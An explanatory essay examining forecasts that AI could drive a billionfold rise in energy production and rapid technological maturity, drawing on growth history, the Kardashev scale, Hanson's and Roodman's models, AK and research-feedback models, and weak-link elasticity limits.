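# Economic growth after superintelligence: could energy production rise a billionfold and most technologies be discovered?

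## What a billion times more energy and most technologies would mean

Some researchers who study the economics of AI expect machines that can do all human work to cause far faster growth than the industrial revolution did. In the strongest versions of this view, world energy production rises a billionfold within decades or even a few years, and civilisation discovers most possible technologies in that time. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Damon Binder notes that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best, while people closer to AI development tend to imagine something much more radical.

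Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Several of the growth estimates assume only AGI and capable robots, so they don't depend on superintelligence. Definitions of AGI vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, so an AI could qualify without being able to do physical work such as construction.

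### Where the idea comes from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work. He called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to computers and AI in 1993, according to EBSCO's *Technological singularity*. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, which he predicted would come in 2045.

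The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* credits Kurzweil with being the first public intellectual of his generation to argue that AI would radically increase economic activity. The economist Robin Hanson focused on the economic meaning of "singularity". In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a break in growth more dramatic than the ones farming and industry brought.

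For a long time, it was unclear how AI software would lead to the production of physical things such as steel and power stations. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked on forecasts of AI progress, gave a detailed account in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that software would improve first, because a better program upgrades every existing chip at once, whereas a new chip design takes months to manufacture and doesn't improve the chips already in use. Next, AI would direct human workers, with a headset allowing it to coach an untrained person through each movement. If the car industry switched to making robots and kept its total output by mass the same, it could produce about a billion human-sized robots a year. Those robots would then build more factories and more robots, and Shulman thought their number could double in months.

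The philosopher MacAskill and the researcher Moorhouse describe much the same sequence as three linked explosions, in intelligence, technology and industry. Their paper is also one source of the billionfold figure. In a note, they suppose that solar farms in space capture 0.1% of the Sun's output and turn a tenth of that into useful work, which would be more than a billion times today's energy consumption (the calculation gives nearly two billion). This estimate covers how much energy is available, but not when or how fast it could be captured, or whether anyone would choose to capture it.

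The alignment researcher Paul Christiano attached dates to something similar in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* episode of October 2023. Asked when AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's whole output, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and warned that the numbers were "pretty made up". He described the industrialisation involved as a factor of a billion from today, "give or take". This was loose, because he had just defined the sphere as a billion times the sunlight reaching Earth, which is more than 8,000 times larger than a billion times present energy use.

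### Three steps, each able to fail

The argument runs as follows: AI automates research, the extra research speeds up technology, and automated industry then expands without waiting for human workers.

The case for automated research rests on AI research effort growing much faster than human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human effort grows about 4% a year. On early-2025 trends, they estimate that AI effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain in computing power. Once total AI effort matches total human effort, the combined effort grows at nearly the AI rate. The 25-fold figure assumes that running 25 times as many copies of a model produces 25 times as much research, which they think is reasonable but open to dispute.

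Research by AI on AI might push the rate higher still, or the acceleration might die out. Their example of the second outcome is the photocopier. The Xerox 914 of 1959 must have sped up work at Xerox, including work on the next copier, but it didn't set off runaway progress in copiers. For AI progress to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort has to yield at least a doubling of software performance. They give that roughly even odds. The broader forecast that AI will match human researchers could also be wrong. Tests with well-defined tasks and quick feedback leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing a direction and waiting days for a result.

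Even if research effort soars, technology might lag, because drug trials take time, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could raise the average even if particle physics stalled. This is reasonable as a claim about average progress, but it weakens the link to industry, because a century of mathematics in a decade would not by itself produce a cheap robot hand.

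Today, a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If machines also supply the labour, production is limited instead by how fast the whole stock of machines, mines and power plants can copy itself. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this industrial growth to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, through three stages: human labourers under AI direction, then fully autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build almost any structure physics allows. Clumsy robots, a scarce material or governments that refuse permits could delay it.

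People accept some of these steps and reject others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and an acceleration of science, yet its growth forecast differs by orders of magnitude from those of the theorists of explosive growth, which usually means world output rising by about 30% a year or more. One can also accept explosive growth without a technology explosion. Binder's first estimates assume automated labour but only production methods that factories use now or have used in the past.

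When the steps depend on one another, doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 70% chance, assuming the previous one has happened, should give all three together about a 34% chance.

### What "most technologies" could mean

"Most" is hard to define because nobody has a list of the possible technologies. Two common readings of it differ greatly.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's modest scenario, everything science and engineering would produce by 2125 at the pace of the past hundred years arrives within ten years. If the last century's progress had been compressed in the same way, starting in 1925, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come late that year, and people would have first walked on the Moon in mid-1929. In economic terms the scenario is less dramatic. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the normal pace to be growth of 1.25% a year in total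 factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital and the usual economic measure of technology. Over a century, that growth multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

The strong reading is technological maturity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a state in which civilisation has developed nearly all the technologies that physics permits, so that its productive power and control over nature are close to the highest attainable. A century of progress might leave humanity near that state or far from it, and we can't tell which without knowing how many inventions remain and how hard the last ones are.

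Forecasts of particular inventions fall somewhere in between. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology to arrive a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents gets to work. The research institute Epoch AI quotes her in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) and splits such forecasts into two claims. The first is that AI would improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant AI workers could then build such technologies within a couple of years. Epoch AI considers this claim largely unexamined, because hardly anyone has worked out how difficult a given technology is. It proposes choosing one technology, fixing the number, speed and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would need. It could name only one public example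 of such work, Binder's study of energy.

Energy production and technology also need not advance together. A mature civilisation might know how to surround the Sun with collectors but choose not to, while one well short of maturity might greatly increase its energy production by copying one adequate solar collector an enormous number of times.

### The arithmetic of a billion

The energy half of the claim can be measured in joules or watts. A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Annual energy production is also a rate, so it can be given in exajoules (EJ, 10<sup>18</sup> joules) per year or in terawatts (TW, 10<sup>12</sup> watts). *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from a world figure of 633 EJ a year, or 20 TW. *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (Bayern Innovativ, 2026) reports a slightly newer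 total from the International Energy Agency, 655 EJ for 2025. The difference is less than two years of growth at the usual pace and does not affect anything below.

The world uses about 20 TW today, and a billion times that is 2×10<sup>22</sup> watts. Divided equally among the roughly eight billion people now alive, it would give each person about an eighth of the world's current use.

A billion times today's energy production is also about 115,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it cannot happen on Earth alone. Fusion would not remove this limit, because all the deuterium in the oceans, the heavy hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn, could sustain that rate for about 25 years, and the planet would still have to shed the heat. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman calls waste heat the toughest of Earth's limits and expects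 it to push industry into space. The same rate of energy production would take only about one part in 19,000 of the Sun's total output.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by how much energy they use: Type I uses all the energy available on its home planet, Type II the full output of its star, and Type III the output of its galaxy. If Type I means all the sunlight striking the planet, humanity would need nearly 9,000 times more energy to reach it. A billionfold increase would put humanity a little over halfway from Type I to Type II, counting in powers of ten.

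A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, so the time it takes depends on the growth rate. A quantity that grows continuously at rate *r* per year doubles every 0.693/*r* years and reaches a billion times its starting size after ln(10<sup>9</sup>)/*r*, or 20.7/*r*, years. Nachtrieb and Smith report that world energy use grew by an average of 2.14% a year from 1964 to 2024, which is fewer than two doublings in sixty years.

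| Steady pace | Doubling time | To equal all sunlight reaching Earth (13 doublings) | To a billionfold (30 doublings) | To the Sun's whole output (44 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 32 years | 420 years | 970 years | 1,430 years |
| 15% a year | 4.6 years | 60 years | 140 years | 200 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 13 years | 30 years | 44 years |
| One doubling every 16 days | 16 days | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |

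The top row assumes that past growth continues, which may overstate the current rate. Energy demand grew by 1.3%, or 8 EJ, in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. At that rate, a billionfold increase would take about 1,600 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith take a 15% growth rate from AI's recent electricity demand and apply it to all energy. That is a big leap, because AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and, by their own projection, would not match all other electricity use until about 2050.

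A doubling every year is slower than Shulman's guess for robots, though a robot population can double without the power supply keeping up. The 16-day figure comes from Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), which calculates how fast a stripped-down solar power system could reproduce itself with unlimited robot labour. Binder treats this as the upper limit that energy sets on growth, and other industries might well be slower. The system he considers is on the ground. By his figures, covering all of Earth's land with such panels would yield about 6,000 TW, about 300 times present energy use, which is only eight of the thirty doublings. The other twenty-two would need different equipment, most of it in space, and his calculation doesn't show that this equipment could copy itself as quickly.

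The size of the target matters much less than which row of the table applies. Cutting the goal from a billionfold to a hundred-millionfold removes only three or four doublings, whereas moving down one row shortens the wait by a factor of at least seven at the top of the table and more than twenty at the bottom. Most of the dispute is therefore about which row is credible. The following sections examine the evidence, beginning with how fast economies have grown in the past.

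## Evidence from the long history of economic growth

World output took centuries to double before the industrial revolution and now takes about two decades. Roodman (2020) compiled inflation-adjusted estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The growth rates below follow from his figures.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
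|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1700 | 0.17% | 410 years |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.8% | 80 years |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913 to 2019 | 3.1% | 22 years |

Between 5000 BCE and 1700, the world economy doubled about every 880 years on average. Growth since 1913 has been roughly forty times faster. The acceleration took two centuries and at first came mainly from population growth. World population rose by 73% between 1700 and 1820, while average income rose by only 8%.

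Energy use grew more slowly than output. From 1820 to 2000, output rose about fiftyfold and energy use about 25-fold, so a jump in economic growth need not bring an equal jump in energy. Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000* estimates that the world used about 13 EJ in 1800, nearly all of it from wood and other plant matter, and 387 EJ in 2000, a thirtyfold rise, or 1.7% a year. Growth was fastest in the 1960s, at 4.5% a year, a doubling time of just under 16 years. Counting growth since 2000, the world has completed between five and six of the thirty doublings since 1800 that a billionfold rise would require.

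Coal use grew about 4% a year from 1800 to the First World War, while total energy use grew about 1.4%. Even so, coal took a century to reach half of the world's energy supply, because it started at under 3%.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson thinks whole economies change in much the same way as the energy supply did. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth. Very occasionally, a new way of producing things starts small inside the old economy, grows faster than it, and becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy. In his account, the doubling time was roughly 230,000 years for the hunting economy, 900 years for the farming economy, and 15 years for the industrial economy.

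He fitted two models to estimates of world output by the economic historian Bradford DeLong. The simpler one adds up four exponential curves. He prefers the other, which combines an old sector *x* and a new sector *y* as (*x*<sup>a</sup> + *y*<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>. When *a* is well above 1, the new sector displaces the old one and the change is abrupt. When *a* is near 0, the sectors help each other and the change is slow. He estimates *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.09 for the arrival of industry. These estimates make sense because farmers and hunters competed for land, while better farming freed workers for factories, which supplied farmers with better tools.

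To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will resemble the earlier ones in how much it speeds up growth and how much the economy grows before it arrives. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he writes that growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, so he expects output to double every week to a month after the next transition. The arithmetic is off, because dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. His shorter range fits his preferred model, in which the industrial economy is still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

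Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* accepts Hanson's history but extrapolates from it differently. The jump factor fell from 250 to 60, so it might fall by another factor of four, to 15, in which case output would double once a year. As some independent support, the essay notes that the number of scientific papers was already doubling every 15 years in the 1700s, long before the economy did, and that computing now doubles about once a year, though it calls the comparison "a shot in the dark".

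| Rule for the next mode | Doubling time | Time for thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's preferred model, earlier jumps repeated | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 9 to 16 months |
| 15 years divided by 250 or by 60 | 3 weeks to 3 months | 1.8 to 7.5 years |
| Jump factor shrinks fourfold each time | 1 year | 30 years |
| Hanson's simple model, earlier jumps repeated | 0.05 to 4 years | 18 months to 120 years |

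All four rules use the same history, yet the time to a billionfold increase in output ranges from nine months to 120 years. Human economies have made only two transitions between growth modes. Hanson adds a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but brain size is not output, and two or three jumps can't show whether the factor is constant, shrinking or random. His forecast also changed. When he announced the work in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time.

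The date of the next transition is just as uncertain. By Hanson's count, the hunting economy doubled nine times, the farming economy seven times and the industrial economy ten times so far, which would make the next transition overdue. If the industrial economy instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075. Across the versions in his paper, the dates range from 1963 to 2162.

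Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple model then predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his data, but his preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise. The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. Its formula implies growth of about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, rising slowly, whereas Roodman's figures show output doubling in those 19 years, or about 3.6% a year. DeLong's series adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to allow for better goods, which explains less than half of the gap.

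### One accelerating curve

Another way to describe the same history is with a single law under which growth speeds up continuously. Let *Y* be world output and suppose that

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*<sup>1+*e*</sup>

The growth rate is then *aY*<sup>*e*</sup>. If *e* is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If *e* is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output follows a hyperbolic curve.

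Such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date. With *e* = 1, an economy that has doubled grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25 and so on, and output passes every finite level within 200 years. For any positive *e*, the time left until output reaches infinity is 1/(*eg*) years, where *g* is the current annual growth rate.

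In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth began to slow within a decade of the forecast.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the curve in 1993. He assumed that before modern times people lived near subsistence, so any improvement in technology soon led to a larger population rather than higher incomes. He also assumed that more people have more ideas, and that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A population twice as large therefore improves its technology twice as fast, and better technology lets the population grow faster still. In the simplest form of this argument, the growth rate is proportional to population,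 which means *e* = 1. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimates from population data reaching back a million years were close to that, at 1.03 and 1.22 depending on the specification.

Roodman, working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to output and added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. His data start in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each. He estimated *e* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, output almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* derives a more usable forecast from the same model, a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

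Changing the inputs moves this date less than it moves Hanson's. Adding older data and annual figures after 1950 gives 2060. Using DeLong's estimates of output gives 2022, a prediction that has already failed, although that version uses data only up to 2000. Using population data alone gives 2175.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he points out that inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not an enormous economy. The model also ignores energy and natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. The people in the model also don't change their behaviour as conditions change. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that artificial intelligence is the most likely cause of another upward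 break.

### Poor data and separate revolutions

Nobody measured world output before modern times. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of notes on the evidence, found only two serious attempts to estimate it over the long run, DeLong's and Angus Maddison's. Both depend heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For most years before 1500, Roodman had no estimate of average income, so he assumed it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling in the century of the Black Death, though historians think European incomes rose after the plague.

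Climate researchers who use similar population figures put the error at 25% in 1700, 75% in year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. When Roodman shifted all of his output figures down, and then up, in line with those margins, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a bias in one direction throughout would matter little, but errors that differ from century to century could change the shape of the curve, which is the main thing in dispute.

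Ben Garfinkel doubts that a single law governed growth throughout history. Defending his essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (Garfinkel, 2020), he argued that growth had different causes in each era. Human evolution may have driven it among foragers. Farming societies grew by clearing land, breeding better crops and accumulating draft animals, and industrial societies grew through fossil fuels and organised research. Part of the surge after 1500 came from potatoes and maize reaching Europe and Asia from the Americas, which could happen only once. When he fitted the accelerating equation to population before 1700, his range for *e* was −0.2 to 0.5, so steady exponential growth fits that period too. He gave this result little weight because the data are poor.

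Another participant in that discussion replied with simple arithmetic. Output grew about fivefold between year 1 and 1700. At the same pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. Roodman's figures show a rise of about fiftyfold, and no plausible error in the data could explain so large a gap, so growth must have sped up at some point. But most of the shortfall comes from before 5000 BCE, when farming was only beginning to spread and output rose by about a quarter in five thousand years. From 5000 BCE to year 1, output doubled about every 950 years, only somewhat slower than the doubling about every 730 years between year 1 and 1700. A single jump when farming took hold explains this at least as well as a smooth curve does.

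Roodman's own results also suggest that growth accelerates in episodes. Using only data up to 1700, he simulated many possible paths for later output, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, even after he updated the model with the earlier surprises. He told Garfinkel that accelerations may well come in episodes, but that this needn't make the future any calmer. Hanson's series of jumps also leads to a singularity if each new growth mode is many times faster than the last and arrives sooner. If the jumps shrink instead, as in the Foresight essay, growth could settle at a high but steady rate.

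### The end of acceleration

Since about 1960, growth has fallen further behind Roodman's model. His fitted curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual average since 2000. Keeping his estimate of *e* but using the actual growth rate moves the date when the model predicts infinite output from 2047 to about 2069, and even that calculation assumes growth is about to start accelerating again.

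In this theory, growth slowed because Kremer's loop works only while extra output leads to extra people, and in the twentieth century richer societies began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that the loop and its breakdown account for both ten thousand years of acceleration and about 150 years of constant growth in income per person in the leading economies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a similar view. As ideas get harder to find, an economy needs ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate, so slower population growth should eventually slow economic growth.

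The American record fits the theory less neatly. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person grew steadily at about 1.7% a year throughout. Defenders of the theory can answer that ideas cross borders and that a rising share of people went into research. If so, two centuries of steady growth came from several changing trends that happened to offset one another. Roodman finds the theory of acceleration more natural than any theory of steady growth, but he can't tell whether the last half-century is a pause or a permanent change.

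If slower population growth did end the acceleration, the slowdown is weak evidence about an economy where machines do the work, because that economy could again turn output into more workers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that the human population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but that such biological limits might matter less once machine intelligence can replace human labour.

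The growth rate of world output has risen about fortyfold since the farming era, so the objection that growth rates never change much is wrong. But this history gives no good reason to think that another jump is due, and two earlier jumps are too few to estimate the size of a third. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which is sympathetic to the idea of acceleration, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. The forecast of a third jump therefore depends much more on what happens when an economy can manufacture its own workers than on extrapolating past growth.

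## What growth models say when machines replace labour

Economists represent an economy with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. A standard one is

*Y* = *AK*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>1−α</sup>

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third. The two exponents sum to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the same number of workers have to run twice as much equipment.

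For this reason an economy can't grow for long just by investing. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the United States as an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and owns capital worth 2.5 years of output. If its workforce and technology stopped growing, its capital would roughly double before replacing worn-out machines took up all its investment. Output would rise by about a quarter and then stop growing. Rich countries avoid this by developing technology that makes each worker about 2% more productive each year.

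### Machines that do the work of people

If machines could do every job, labour would no longer be a separate input in fixed supply. The formula would reduce to *Y* = *AK*, which economists call the AK model. Doubling the machines would then double output, however many there already were. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and a fraction *δ* of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate *sA* − *δ*. In their review of this research, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

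Growth in this model can continue indefinitely at a slow rate. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, *A* is 0.4, and the American values then give growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. For 30% growth at the same investment rate, capital would have to produce 1.75 times its own value every year. If the economy invested half of its output, 0.7 times would be enough. The forecast therefore depends on the cost of the machines that replace workers, and the AK model doesn't determine that cost.

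In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu modelled an economy in which investors can buy digital workers as well as ordinary capital, and technology stands still. Growth in the model exceeds 30% a year if the equipment for one digital worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*<sup>10/7</sup>, where *s* is the share of output invested. If that share is 20%, the limit is $15,000. They estimated that the equipment would actually cost about $15,000 too, based on chip prices at the time and a guess that the human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

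In their formula, growth is proportional to the cost raised to the power −0.7, so a machine worker that cost ten times as much would cut growth from 30% to 6%. The assumed $15,000 buys computing power but not a robot body. The calculation also assumes that capital depreciates at far less than 30% a year, which is doubtful for chips that become obsolete within a few years. But growth could also be faster than calculated, because the formula assumes that chips never get cheaper, although they have done so for decades.

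Machines also need space and materials. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input, which they call land, that receives 5% of income, slightly more than natural resources receive today. Long-run growth is then the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of income, 0.05. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity in American private business has grown 1.2% a year since 1950. At that rate, the economy in this model would grow 24% a year, compared with only 1.8% in an economy where labour is fixed and capital receives a third of income.

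But an economy could take a very long time to reach the higher rate. With US values for investment, depreciation and output per unit of capital, growth would be only about 12% after eighty years. The result also assumes that machines can partly substitute for land. If they can't, landowners end up with nearly all income, and output stops growing.

Trammell and Korinek argue that full automation will probably come eventually even if robots never become cheaper. As long as technology keeps raising wages, a fixed-price robot that can do all human work will eventually cost less than the people it replaces. This argument doesn't imply a date, so it can't support a forecast of explosive growth in the next few decades.

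### The research loop

Output also pays for research, and research raises output. Let β be the exponent on capital in the production function. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. If output doubles, an economy that keeps investing the same shares doubles its spending on machines and on research. In time, the extra machines multiply output by 2<sup>β</sup> and the extra research multiplies it by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. Together they multiply output by 2<sup>β+*r*</sup>, so each doubling leads to more than another doubling if

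β + *r* > 1

When this condition holds, growth speeds up along a hyperbolic curve like the one Roodman fitted to historical data. When the sum is below one, each round of feedback is weaker than the last.

Erdil and Besiroglu take *r* to be 0.32, based on research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how much harder ideas have become to find. If production still needs human workers, β is about a third and the sum is 0.65, so automating research alone wouldn't make growth explode at this value of *r*. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automated research may not be enough by itself. If machines do all the work and land takes 5% of income, β is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27, well above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. With *r* at 0.32, β needs to be only 0.68 to reach that threshold, and with β at 0.95, growth would still explode if ideas became much harder to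 find.

The value of *r* differs between fields of research, and advances in one field can help another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that feed one another, and the loop in which higher output pays for more research. One simulation fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. With the model set to match recent trends in AI, output grows towards infinity within six years. This is much less automation than the one-sector calculation requires, because fast progress in software spreads to the other sectors.

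Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that machines can do all production and research, but he finds no explosion. In his model, output eventually grows in proportion to the economy's total computing power, or compute. Automated research raises the growth rate by a fixed proportion, about a third if *r* is 0.32. By his figures, the world's compute rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year, so even this model could produce very fast growth.

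Growth doesn't accelerate in Restrepo's model because he takes the growth of compute as given. If a richer economy bought more chips, as it surely would, higher output would lead to more compute, which would raise output further. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) ask for models in which the economy has to produce its own compute. They doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The performance of microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although the graphics chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer.

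### Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict, and Hammond's reply

Besides the research loop and the fast-growing digital workforce, Erdil and Besiroglu give a third argument for explosive growth. If AI took over a large share of work within a few years, output would jump even if the long-run growth rate stayed the same. They also examine nine objections, including regulation, inputs that can't grow quickly, failures to make AI do what people want, slow automation and a preference for goods made by humans.

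They take regulation seriously, but think governments would generally need lasting worldwide coordination to hold growth down, despite strong incentives to use AI and the falling cost of training it. They are less persuaded by arguments about physical limits, because the people who make them seldom calculate how much growth the limits would still allow. They also think those who expect people to reject AI-made goods often fail to imagine AI that can do everything a person does. None of the nine objections persuaded them to rule out explosive growth. In 2023 they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even, and warned that this forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

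Samuel Hammond's essay *The limits to explosive growth*, for the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises the models themselves. He calls the AK result a knife edge because growth eventually falls to zero if the exponent on capital is slightly below one, and output becomes infinite if it is slightly above one.

This is true in the very long run, but it matters much less over thirty doublings. Suppose the exponent is 0.95, technology stands still and nothing wears out. A machine stock that starts out growing at 30% a year would still be growing at 21% a year after a thousandfold expansion and 11% after a billionfold one. The billionfold expansion would take about 120 years, instead of the 69 it would take at a constant 30%.

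Hammond's doubts about research are more damaging. He expects *r* to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough, since nobody knows whether a value estimated from a few decades of human research would hold for an effort thousands of times larger. He also argues that increasing returns in one industry don't add up to increasing returns for the whole economy, because a better way to make pizza does little for hamburgers. If he is right about *r*, the research loop dies out, but the AK mechanism would still work because it needs only machines that can copy themselves.

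His other main objection is that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. That is a good reason to doubt that ordinary consumers would pay for a billionfold expansion. But weak consumer demand wouldn't stop a government or company that wanted the machines for its own purposes, such as military power or computing.

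### The arithmetic of weak links

The models so far assume that machines can do every kind of work. Many economists, however, expect that even with AI the economy will still have what they call weak links, components that can make a whole system fail even when nearly everything else works. For example, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, a scarce input holds back the whole. Suppose *F* is the quantity of work that stays fixed and *M* is the quantity of work that machines do. A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combines them as

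*Y* = (*aF*<sup>−*k*</sup> + *bM*<sup>−*k*</sup>)<sup>−1/*k*</sup>, where *k* = (1 − σ)/σ

If *F*, *M* and *Y* all start at 1, then *a* and *b* are the shares of total cost that go to each kind of work. When σ is below 1, *k* is positive, so as *M* grows without limit the term *bM*<sup>−*k*</sup> shrinks to zero. Only the fixed work remains in the formula, and output can rise no higher than

(1/*a*)<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

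times its starting level. Jones and Tonetti derive the same limit. If the fixed work makes up 5% of costs, output can rise at most 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 but 160,000-fold at 0.8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Limit if two-thirds of costs are fixed work | Limit if 5% are | Limit if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 3.6 times | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times | 100 times |
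| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8,000 times | 1 million times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 160,000 times | 100 million times |
| 0.9 | 38 times | 500 billion times | 10<sup>18</sup> times |

A billionfold rise in output needs an elasticity of about 0.87 if 5% of costs are fixed, and about 0.82 if 1% are. The column for two-thirds matches a case that Jones and Tonetti consider, in which AI does all cognitive work in unlimited amounts while physical work and everything else stay the same. They put cognitive work at a third of American output. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise that output by less than a fifth. Software accounts for 2% of output, and an unlimited supply of it would add only about 2% even with an elasticity of 0.5.

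The usual reply is that once machines did 95% of the work, the people who used to do it would move to the remaining 5%. If labour earns two-thirds of all income and that remaining work is done entirely by people, about thirteen times as many people could do it. Assuming they were as good at it as the people already there, every limit in the 5% column would rise about 13-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, output could then rise 270-fold instead of 20-fold. But this gain happens only once and adds fewer than four doublings. A billionfold rise would still need an elasticity of about 0.86.

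The right elasticity is hard to know. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, which isn't quite the same as the elasticity between tasks. Such estimates come from modest changes in prices and quantities, and no economy has had a millionfold surplus of one input and a shortage of another. In that situation, people would look hard for ways to do without the scarce input, but they might not find any. At the elasticities economists have measured, output could not rise anywhere near a billionfold if the amount of work in tasks that make up 5% of costs were permanently fixed.

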